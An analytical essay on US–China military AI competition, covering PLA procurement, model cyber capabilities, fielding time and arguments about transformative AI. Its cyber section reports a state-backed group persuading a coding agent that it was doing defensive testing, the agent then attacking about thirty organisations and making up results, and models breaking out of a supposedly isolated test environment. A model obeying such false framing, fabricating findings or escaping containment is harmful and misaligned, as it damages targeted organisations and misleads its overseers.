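The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is much better documented. According to The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks, and in July 2025 it won a $200 million Pentagon contract. Talks later broke down because Anthropic would not waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously used only for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. Rozouvan and Barton (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps confirmed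 on the record, citing department guidance, that his service would not use Claude in Maven. The Pentagon had written to Anthropic on 4 March, five days before Feinberg's memo.

In the middle of a war, the Pentagon was making Maven permanent while removing Claude, a model inside it. Its leaders evidently thought they could manage without Claude, or at least that the quarrel was worth the disruption. We can infer little from this about whether they could manage without frontier models altogether, since the Pentagon also had a contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

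The Cipher Brief reported that under that contract the military can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons, sensors or the equipment that troops carry. A headquarters with a good connection can use them, but a unit under heavy jamming may not be able to. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to develop AI that works with poor communications, but the project is at an early stage.

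### What the PLA has asked for

Outsiders know much less about Chinese use, and most of what they know comes from documents showing what the PLA wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul searched a larger collection of procurement documents with keywords and a language model, used the model to translate each document and extract the details, and read a large subset themselves. They concentrated on command, intelligence, surveillance, targeting, communications and cyber operations.

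The PLA requested a system to predict the course of events from open sources, software to automatically match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, and a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Many requests concerned finding ships and submarines. Probasco and colleagues think decision-support systems particularly attract the PLA because it has little trust in its own officers' judgement.

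Most of the requests involved small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so the PLA was probably experimenting. The collection includes no classified documents or major weapons systems. The researchers did not count requests by type, because many were too vague to classify, and they could not tell which had led to a working product. The documents are no longer online, and CSET did not cite them individually because they are sensitive, so readers have to request them to check its interpretation.

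*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) covers three years of requests from the Chinese military, several of which name DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models. In August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, answer questions, write documents, and analyse flight paths and images. Another document specified DeepSeek for the command and control of a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a practice network for attack and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

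Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of similar PLA procurement documents over six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek, although Reuters, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2025), could not verify all of them. Two US House committees cited further records in November 2026, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). A notice from October 2024 requested models from Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, for a military office network. A notice dated 10 July requested DeepSeek for a cyber range. It used the same two phrases about attack and penetration as the Anhui request, so it may be for a later stage of the same project. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

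The PLA has also asked for American chips by name. In May 2025 one of its laboratories requested sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are export-controlled data-centre chips, to study how to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In July 2025 another buyer wanted a server with Nvidia's weaker H20s for simulation. A year earlier, a PLA unit had sought ten million core-hours on a supercomputer cluster from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips, which would have let it use controlled chips without buying them.

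McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, so they favour tighter controls. They acknowledge that they can't measure how many American chips the PLA uses from procurement documents, and that many of the requests specify domestic technology. They promised a fuller study of the models and chips, but CSET's list of reports did not include one as of October 2026.

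WireScreen, a company that traces Chinese business ties, separately analyzed more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that more than 540 of them name a particular AI chip, and The Wire China reported that nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800. Costello, who wrote the study, concluded in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026) that US export controls had caused friction and shortages but had not stopped Chinese military access. A Chinese university with close ties to the PLA still bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026).

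### Is an older model good enough?

Sixteen H100s are too few to train a frontier model. Each performs roughly 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If the laboratory sustained a third of that rate on all sixteen, it would need about 600 years to reach 10^26 operations. Running a smaller model is much easier. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two 80-gigabyte H100s. The laboratory could run several copies of both the models it named, or train them further on its own data. Neither model was close to the frontier in May 2025.

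The laboratory's choice fits what some practitioners call the "good enough" argument. Translating an intercept or summarising a patrol report has a more or less fixed standard. Once a model meets it, a better one adds little, and a rival that meets it six months later is at a disadvantage only for those six months. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official who now works for a security company, told The Cipher Brief that beyond this point "the advantage shifts from model quality to speed of deployment", and to access to operational data and links with command systems. The Cipher Brief cited estimates that open Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months. Carlos Perez of TrustedSec, another security company, warned that China also has unpublished models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

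American experience supports Estes on the importance of data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied how decision-support systems could help with two slow jobs, resupplying artillery with ammunition and planning air strikes, which takes 72 hours under the current procedure. In both cases, they found the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which sits in PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets in individual units. A stronger model would probably make better sense of messy spreadsheets, but units would still have to share them first.

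The argument that a good-enough model will do is much weaker for long tasks. Suppose a model must complete twenty steps without help, and a single mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will succeed in about 36 percent of attempts, while one that does so 99 percent of the time will succeed in about 82 percent. The two would look almost equally good at summarising one report, but a commander could hand a whole planning job only to the second, and somebody would still have to check its work. A plan also has to work against an enemy who may have a better planner, so, unlike a translation, it has no fixed standard to meet.

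An open-weight model can also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per weight, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of sixteen H100s. Bresnick (2026) likewise argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that fusing sensor data, training and running language models, and decision support all need advanced computing power, whereas several uses of computer vision do not. An army short of chips can still use smaller models, and PLA researchers have been training small specialised ones on the outputs of American models.

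The evidence on translation, searching and summarising favours the sceptics of frontier models. The PLA asked for tools that used models that were already public, and no source shows that a newer model would have made these tools much more useful to a commander. The case for using the newest models in command depends on them doing longer and more independent work, and little public evidence shows that any army has yet trusted a model with such work.

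### How a model attacks or defends a network

In cyber operations, a model can carry out a long task with constant feedback. The operator gives it material such as source code or a description of the machines on a network, and connects it to security tools through a program that passes text between them. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the model then writes the next command. Attackers can use this loop to gain access to a machine or steal files, and defenders can use it to find flaws and write a patch for each.

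Much of a model's work on cyberattacks can be checked automatically, because an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) either gives access to the target computer or fails. An attacker can therefore let a model try many times and keep the attempt that works. An intelligence officer can't do the same with a stack of unverified summaries.

The best-documented real case is a spying campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the group connected Anthropic's coding agent to a set of largely open-source tools and told the agent it was doing defensive testing. The agent then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, with people stepping in only at a few decision points. It looked for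 flaws, exploited them, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted what it stole. It broke into a small number of the targets.

The agent also exaggerated its findings and made up some results, so the operators had to check them by hand. Models can also succeed at getting into systems they were not supposed to reach. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment it believed was isolated and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who removed the models' safeguards and failed to isolate them properly. A military cyber unit that made the same mistake in a crisis could attack a country it had not meant to attack.

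### What the tests show

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 on how well AI models could carry out a simulated attack on a company network. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress. No public model completed the attack, but the best model of early 2026 got through more than half of it, completing nearly six times as many steps as its predecessor. A full attempt cost about £65.

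Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a large advance. The company held it back from general release and reported that the model, working on its own, had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

The US government soon restricted foreign access to such models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to apply for licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. The company couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that after two weeks the company got permission to release one of the models, Mythos 5, to certain federal agencies and companies. The other, Fable 5, was still unavailable at the start of July. The order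 is good evidence that officials thought the newest models dangerous in the wrong hands, though it doesn't establish that the models were.

Kitson also reported that a Chinese open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM 5.2, already matched the leading American laboratories' models on some cyber benchmarks. Three weeks later, a joint government test by Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a wide gap on harder tasks between Kimi K3 and the leading closed models. The test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours. The hardest outcome to achieve with each flaw was running the attacker's own code on the target computer.

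| Result | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws on which the model could run the attacker's code, out of 41 | 0 | about 20 |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall on the browser test, up from 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the table suggests. Ten attempts is also a very small sample, and one success is compatible with a true rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

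In July, Kimi K3 got just over halfway through its simulated network, roughly as far as the best public models got through the network in the British report from March. If the two networks are similarly difficult, the best open-weight model was about four to six months behind on that kind of task. It was further behind on writing complete exploits for the browser, where it never fully succeeded.

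That gap may have narrowed quickly. In a November 2026 joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China wrote that an American developer had found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own about as well as Mythos Preview. They added that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology considered it the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations, and that anyone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

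The committees concluded that nobody could still assume a safe lead of six months in cybersecurity. Their own example suggests a lag of about five months behind Mythos Preview, and by September Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5. American developers also have a commercial interest in warning about free Chinese competitors. Even so, by the autumn an openly available model rivalled Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release in the spring.

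### How much a better model helps an attacker

Attackers don't always need the best model available. In late September and early October 2026, intruders broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for AI-assisted penetration testing, running on a DeepSeek model. Only a detailed investigation could establish how much of the work the model did, but the attacker evidently broke in without a restricted American model.

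An older model is enough to attack a target with old weaknesses. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far relied on familiar failings such as unpatched software, default passwords and exposed services, and that AI doesn't yet give attackers access where basic security is sound. But once the defenders of a well-protected target have used this spring's best model to find and repair its flaws, an attacker with an equally good model will find much less to exploit. A newer model may find flaws that the older one missed, and whoever has it first can exploit or repair them first. This is the main reason to think a lead of a few months could be worth more in cyber operations than in translation.

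The same lead helps defenders only if they act on it in time. An American agency with five months' head start could search its own software and fix the flaws it found before a rival had a comparable model. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that frontier models already find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, the head start would leave the agency with a long list of unrepaired flaws. They also point out that the June order cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning. Restricting a model to keep it from attackers can also keep it from friendly defenders.

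Attackers with a good model also still need operational skill. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the models' attacks tended to be fairly easy to detect, and that performance fell sharply when a model had to manage several processes at once. Spies and military planners usually want an intrusion to stay hidden for months. China has managed that without frontier models. Probasco and colleagues cite Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, Chinese campaigns against American telecommunications and other critical infrastructure. Volt Typhoon began in 2021, before any language model could have done much of the work. Better models might allow more such campaigns with fewer experts, but a state with many experts would gain less than one with few.

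Even a successful cyberattack may have little effect on a war. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used, but Ukraine kept fighting. Defenders can often restore a network or switch to another, whereas they have to replace a destroyed bridge or air-defence radar. A cyberattack is more dangerous when ships, aircraft or troops are ready to exploit the hours of confusion it causes.

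## From a better model to a stronger force

Ship and aircraft crews can exploit a few hours of confusion on the enemy's networks only if they have the right equipment and have practised for it. This preparation can take much longer than training a model. A country's model lead is how long it has an AI capability before its rival does, and its fielding time is how long it then takes to get its forces using that capability in operations. A country with a long fielding time can go to war with the weaker force even if it has had the better model throughout.

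### The navy that invented the aircraft carrier

The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but made poor use of it. The navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, so its officers valued carriers mainly for launching planes to spot for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could serve as a mobile airfield and strike on its own. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) used the case in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* to warn that the United States could likewise invent a technology that others use better.

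In Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an armed force has to change to use it. In a 2010 book, quoted in an Air University review, he called these factors "financial intensity" and "organizational capital". The cost depends on the price of each piece of hardware and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The organisational change is hardest when an innovation alters what a force sees as its main job, or threatens the standing of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

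If an innovation is cheap and fits existing habits, rivals copy it quickly and the inventor's advantage is brief. If it is expensive, only rich countries can follow. If it demands deep organisational change, rich countries can fail too, and Horowitz thinks this is one of the main ways the balance of power shifts. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and never did. By 2018, China's navy had worked on it for two decades and was only beginning to get good at it.

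A lock-on module for a small drone is cheap, uses civilian technology and barely changes the pilot's job, so the theory predicts that both armies in Ukraine would soon have it, as they did. Project Maven, originally a tool for analysing drone video, also threatened nobody's career. Horowitz contrasts it with the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. The US military never funded its production, which he blames on bureaucratic resistance.

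It is harder to tell whether frontier models will favor the richest countries or spread widely. Horowitz wrote that if only the wealthiest countries and companies could afford the computing power to create advanced algorithms, AI might widen their lead. He added that a finished algorithm needs far less computing power to run and can spread like any other software. He was writing about narrow systems, before ChatGPT. Both points have grown stronger since then, because training costs have risen enormously and developers have given away the weights of capable models.

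### Why electricity took half a century

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that AI is more like electricity than like any weapon. Both are general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and reach their full value only in combination with other inventions. Factory owners gained very little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, which required rebuilding the factory. Industry had its first dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

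Armed forces were no quicker. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully into its operations, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. In 1904 Russian forces jammed the radios of Japanese battleships in one of the first uses of electronic warfare, but Russia's weak electrical industry kept it from electrifying its forces as thoroughly as Britain did. Russian electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

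Ding and Dafoe conclude from this comparison that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. The industry supplies engineers as well as equipment, and it makes the whole economy better at producing weapons. The number of people involved can be very large. The British army corps that maintained electrical and mechanical equipment had 158,000 members by May 1945.

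Horowitz suggested that commercial AI might spread fast enough to narrow the gap between military powers. Ding and Dafoe disagree, because installing one dynamo does not electrify a navy. Both can be right, since individual products such as lock-on modules may spread within months while the larger transformation takes decades and favours countries with a deep AI industry. If so, civilian use matters to military power. The Cipher Brief cited a Stanford University index that ranked the United States 24th for AI adoption, at 28 percent, compared with 61 percent for Singapore.

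Electricity is a single case, and probably a slow one. It needed power stations, cables and new buildings, whereas staff officers can run a language model on computers they already have. The history is more useful as a warning about predictions. Inventors and journalists of the 1890s expected electric rays that would destroy whole armies, but the most important military uses were in communications. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who championed electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

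### Data and judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2020) start from the economic rule that when bread gets cheaper, people want more butter. They argue that AI makes prediction easier, in the statistical sense of filling in missing information, such as naming the object in a picture or estimating where a convoy will be tomorrow. A decision also needs data to predict from, a judgement about what is worth doing, and an action. As prediction gets easier, good data and sound judgement become more valuable, and an armed force that lacks them gains little from a better model.

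They sort military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: errors in targeting |
| **Difficult judgements** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

A machine with a clear goal can still fail if its data are poor. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributed the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the battery that hit the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so its crew had an incomplete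 picture of the airspace. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that in both cases crews trusted the computer's classification of the threat over human observations that contradicted it. A faster computer would not have supplied the missing data, and a more persuasive one might have made the crews even less likely to question it.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect an intelligent enemy to respond to good predictions by changing its behaviour, which makes the existing data out of date. Russian troops, for example, altered their camouflage to defeat Ukrainian recognition systems.

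Their essay is six years old, and AI now does some of the work they assigned to people. A frontier model can draft a plan or spot that two vague reports concern the same vehicle, and its general knowledge can make up for some gaps in the data. But that knowledge can't reveal where a missile launcher moved last night if no sensor detected it. Somebody also has to decide how many lives a bridge is worth, and officers need practice making such decisions with a machine's advice. Collecting data and training officers both add to fielding time.

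### Leads measured in months

A simple sum shows how a technical lead can disappear. It is an illustration, with invented numbers:

fielded lead = model lead + rival's fielding time − own fielding time

Suppose the leader has a model lead of 9 months but needs 24 months to field the capability, while the rival needs 12. The rival gets the capability in month 9 and fields it in month 21, three months before the leader. The leader's fielded lead is therefore 9 + 12 − 24 = −3 months.

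Now suppose the capability is pure software that runs on computers soldiers already have. The leader deploys it in six weeks and the rival in three. Nine months is about 39 weeks, so the fielded lead is 39 + 3 − 6 = 36 weeks. The leader still takes twice as long as its rival to deploy, but it keeps more than nine-tenths of its lead. This is one reason a few months' advantage could be worth more in cyber operations than in drones.

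The time a military takes to field AI changes its lead only if its rival takes more or less time. The Cipher Brief called the American lead of three to seven months "effectively meaningless" for military purposes because armed forces take years to absorb AI. But if both sides need five years, a seven-month lead in models becomes a seven-month lead in fielded systems. The magazine's conclusion is more plausible if it rests on how much long projects vary in length. A 15 percent overrun on a five-year American project would add nine months, enough to erase the whole lead.

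The sum leaves out quantity, since a force that fields a hundred drones first may lose to one that fields ten thousand a little later. It also treats the capability as fixed, but a country that finishes its hardware late can install the newest model it has by then, which may be better than the one its rival has already fielded. The follower can also copy what worked and skip the failures, as the American and Japanese navies did with the carrier.

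### American programmes for drones and autonomy

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Current and former defence officials suggested to DefenseScoop (2025) that it had delivered hundreds by the deadline. The Washington Times (2025) gave the same rough count and noted that the exact number is classified. DroneXL's *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks* (2025), drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report, attributed much of the delay to procurement mistakes and drones that repeatedly failed in testing.

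Officials told MeriTalk, a trade publication, that the Pentagon had also contracted for thousands more drones. The programme's supporters say it was always meant to change how the Pentagon buys new technology, and it may have done so. But the contracted drones still had to reach troops. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of US military policy, also reported that the Congressional Research Service still found technical problems and unclear costs.

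The Pentagon has since kept changing who is in charge of its drone programs. The Washington Times reported in November 2025 that the Pentagon had moved Replicator from the Defense Innovation Unit to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. In summer 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of another post, a manager for unmanned systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters.

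Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon is to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and that the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027, more than four years after Replicator began. A new command of this type needs authority from Congress, although the memo says Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. The memo also sets a deadline of 4 December 2026 for telling the services to create robotics career fields. By Horowitz's theory, this could be one of the most useful steps, because it gives drone specialists a route to promotion that doesn't depend on pilots or ship captains. In the short run, though, the reorganisation may slow fielding while its leaders negotiate over budgets and authority.

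Larger drones will take longer. The Air Force wants 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to fly with crewed fighters, by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). By June 2026, the Navy had still not fully carried out the reforms in its 2021 plan for unmanned systems, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Jamison (2026) describes GAO's review in *GAO Urges Navy to Accelerate Robotic, Autonomous Systems Development*. GAO also reported on 3 December, in *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, that the services' wider reforms of how they buy weapons risk missing their goals.

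The American record in software is better. Maven took more than five years to spread from its first army trial to every combatant command, but staff could then use Claude, a model that did not exist when the trial began, through the same system. Once an armed force has connected its data and trained its people, it can replace the model in much less time than that work took. Aaron Estes, the former intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and "trusted operational use" because they lack clean data, clear authority and links to older systems.

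### China's factories and the PLA's officers

China makes most of the world's small civilian drones, which gives it an advantage in producing military ones. Bresnick found requests for large quantities of small, cheap drones in the PLA's procurement documents. Civilian output is only a rough guide to how many the PLA could field, because military drones also need explosives, resistance to jamming and trained crews. Still, a country that already has the factories, suppliers and workers can expand production sooner than one that starts without them. Ding and Dafoe's history of electricity suggests that this matters a great deal in a long war.

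The PLA's small contracts and short deadlines should also help it learn quickly, since a failure costs little and a success can lead to a larger order. Bresnick thinks the PLA expects many modest improvements to existing equipment to add up. That approach requires less organisational change than building a new kind of force, so under Horowitz's theory it should spread faster.

But a six-month contract deadline covers only delivery, and fielding time runs until units use the product in operations. In the earlier example, the United States had a 9-month model lead and took 24 months to field its tool. If PLA units need six months after delivery to adopt theirs, China's fielding time is 12 months and it fields first. If they need eighteen, China's fielding time is also 24 months and the United States keeps its whole lead. Outsiders don't know which figure is closer to the truth. American auditors,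 officials and journalists exposed Replicator's failures, but comparable Chinese failures would mostly stay secret, so the PLA may look faster than it is.

The PLA's command culture gives some reason to expect delays. The PLA hopes decision-support systems will make up for an officer corps that Bresnick describes as weak and inexperienced, and many of its requests are for systems to use at the operational and strategic levels. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that people do better than machines at strategy and command, where data are sparse and judgement is difficult. In 2020 they asked whether the PLA had the skill, flexibility and experience to make AI work in wartime. If they are right, the PLA wants AI to replace the judgement that officers need to use it well.

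An army that keeps decisions at the top might still adopt some kinds of AI more easily. Horowitz observed that autocracies' distrust of their own people gives them a reason to hand decisions to algorithms. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that commanders can automate a decision when they can specify in advance what to do in each case. A missile strike on known airfields, planned over years, comes closer to meeting that condition than the months of fighting that might follow.

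The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so it has no combat record with any of these systems. American forces used Maven on a large scale against Iran in 2026. That experience is valuable, but Iran could do much less than China could to jam American networks or attack the headquarters that depend on them. Experience can also make a force too attached to methods that worked before, as the Royal Navy was to its battleships.

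### When AI speeds up the fielding

All these estimates assume that people do most of the work of fielding, and AI is changing that. A model can write the program that connects a new sensor to an old launcher, suggest a cheaper airframe for a drone, and run thousands of simulated flights overnight to find the conditions in which the drone crashes. Lindsay (2023), though a sceptic, acknowledged in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial AI was already debugging code and automating factories.

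AI models have improved rapidly on tests of software work. In the British government's tests of a simulated network attack, the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as a leading model from eighteen months earlier. By July, the strongest closed models could finish a 32-step attack in most attempts. These tests measure technical work and give little evidence of how fast an armed force can adopt the results, but connecting and securing software is a large part of fielding AI.

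The effect on the fielded lead depends on which steps AI can shorten. In the earlier example, suppose that half of each side's fielding time is technical work, and that AI makes this half ten times faster for both. The leader's fielding time falls from 24 months to 13.2, and the rival's from 12 months to 6.6. The leader saves more time because it was slower to begin with, so it now fields first, with a lead of 9 + 6.6 − 13.2 = 2.4 months. Shorter fielding times therefore make the model lead matter more, which is the best reply to the claim that bureaucracy cancels out every advantage in AI.

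The result reverses if the leader's delays are mostly institutional. Suppose only 4 of its 24 months are technical work, compared with 6 of the rival's 12. The same tools cut the leader's time to 20.4 months and the rival's to 6.6, and the fielded lead falls to −4.8 months, worse than before. Better design tools might have helped with Replicator's test failures, which were at least partly technical, but AI is much less likely to speed up a vote in Congress or a dispute over who should command the drones.

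Munitions take a long time to produce because factories have to make them. Britain had 154 aircraft when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by its end four years later, according to figures that Ding and Dafoe cite. AI may help design a missile that is easier to build, but manufacturers still have to expand the plants that make its motor and explosive. Models that can build their own successors, or run factories with few people, might speed up production a great deal, but no armed force can count on them yet.

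Training also takes time, since crews need to practise together and commanders need to learn when a system fails. Certification, which establishes that a weapon is safe and effective enough to use, needs testers, and the Pentagon has been losing them. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported GAO's finding that staff cuts in test oversight had let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Cutting tests shortens the official fielding time, but troops then have to discover the faults themselves, and they may stop using a system that has failed them once.

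Simulated tests can replace some real ones, but they depend on their designers' assumptions about the enemy. Lindsay recalls that David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and that the Soviet Union could change its weapons and decoys on the day of an attack. He was writing about older kinds of AI, but the same objection would apply to a modern model's simulations.

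Parnas also pointed out that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam people wrote debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A model could now write many of those repairs in minutes. That is a large gain for an army already at war, but an army at peace has to guess which repairs it will need.

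## The argument that transformative AI would decide the contest

If a model can repair military software in minutes, a much better one might design the weapon, the factory that makes it and the next model. Transformative AI of that kind doesn't exist yet. Some of the people closest to the technology expect it within a few years, and they think it could settle the military contest between the United States and China in favour of whichever country has it first. Their argument has five premises:

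1. More compute produces better models.
2. Better models automate AI research.
3. Automated research widens the leader's lead.
4. The leader turns that lead into weapons, cyber power, intelligence and industrial production.
5. It does so before the rival catches up or reacts.

The leader gets a decisive advantage, a military lead so large that the rival can neither resist nor deter it, only if all five premises hold. If each premise is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only 33 percent likely. The 80 percent is an invented figure, but the example shows how someone can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion, and why a government might worry about an outcome it thinks probably won't happen.

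### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of this argument in June 2024 in a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. They would be superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost all mental work. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technical lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. If progress were fast enough, a lead of months might be decisive. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis.

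Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more cautious in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Amodei thought it possible that they would then turn a temporary lead into a durable one, because AI can help make better AI. If China did get the chips, he thought it might pull ahead militarily even with AI no better than America's, because it has a large industrial base and could direct more talent and money to military uses.

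By September 2026, Amodei was worried about the speed of AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and he called on companies to slow down. He still feared a Chinese lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that Chinese projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. In November, Amodei proposed legal speed limits on self-improving AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), while keeping the export controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the controls, though speed limits would slow its work too.

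*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They agree that superintelligence could upset the balance of power but doubt that rivals would wait while one country built it. They expect each great power to threaten to sabotage the others' AI projects to deter them from a bid for dominance.

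### Compute and better models

The evidence is strongest for the first premise. Amodei says that, other things being equal, models improve smoothly across many mental tasks as developers train them on a larger scale, a pattern he helped document at OpenAI. In his illustration, each tenfold increase in training cost raises the share of important coding tasks a model solves by 20 percentage points, from 20 percent at $1 million to 40 percent at $10 million and 60 percent at $100 million.

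New ideas keep making it cheaper to reach a given level. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the cost was falling by a factor of about four a year. If both sides get the new ideas at the same time, a developer with less compute reaches the same level after a delay of

delay in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(4).

A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about twenty months behind, and one with a half or a third would be six to nine and a half months behind. Amodei guessed in his essay that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. He judged its V3 model to be close to American models seven to ten months older. This gives the estimate some support, but Amodei supplied both the rate used in it and the judgement of V3, and the comparison covers only one company.

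A follower can also reduce the delay without more chips. In a paper on how AI might develop by 2028, Anthropic attributed Chinese laboratories' closeness to the frontier to their talent, their use of loopholes in the export rules, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Compute helps produce better models, but a compute advantage yields a smaller model lead the more the follower can copy from the leader.

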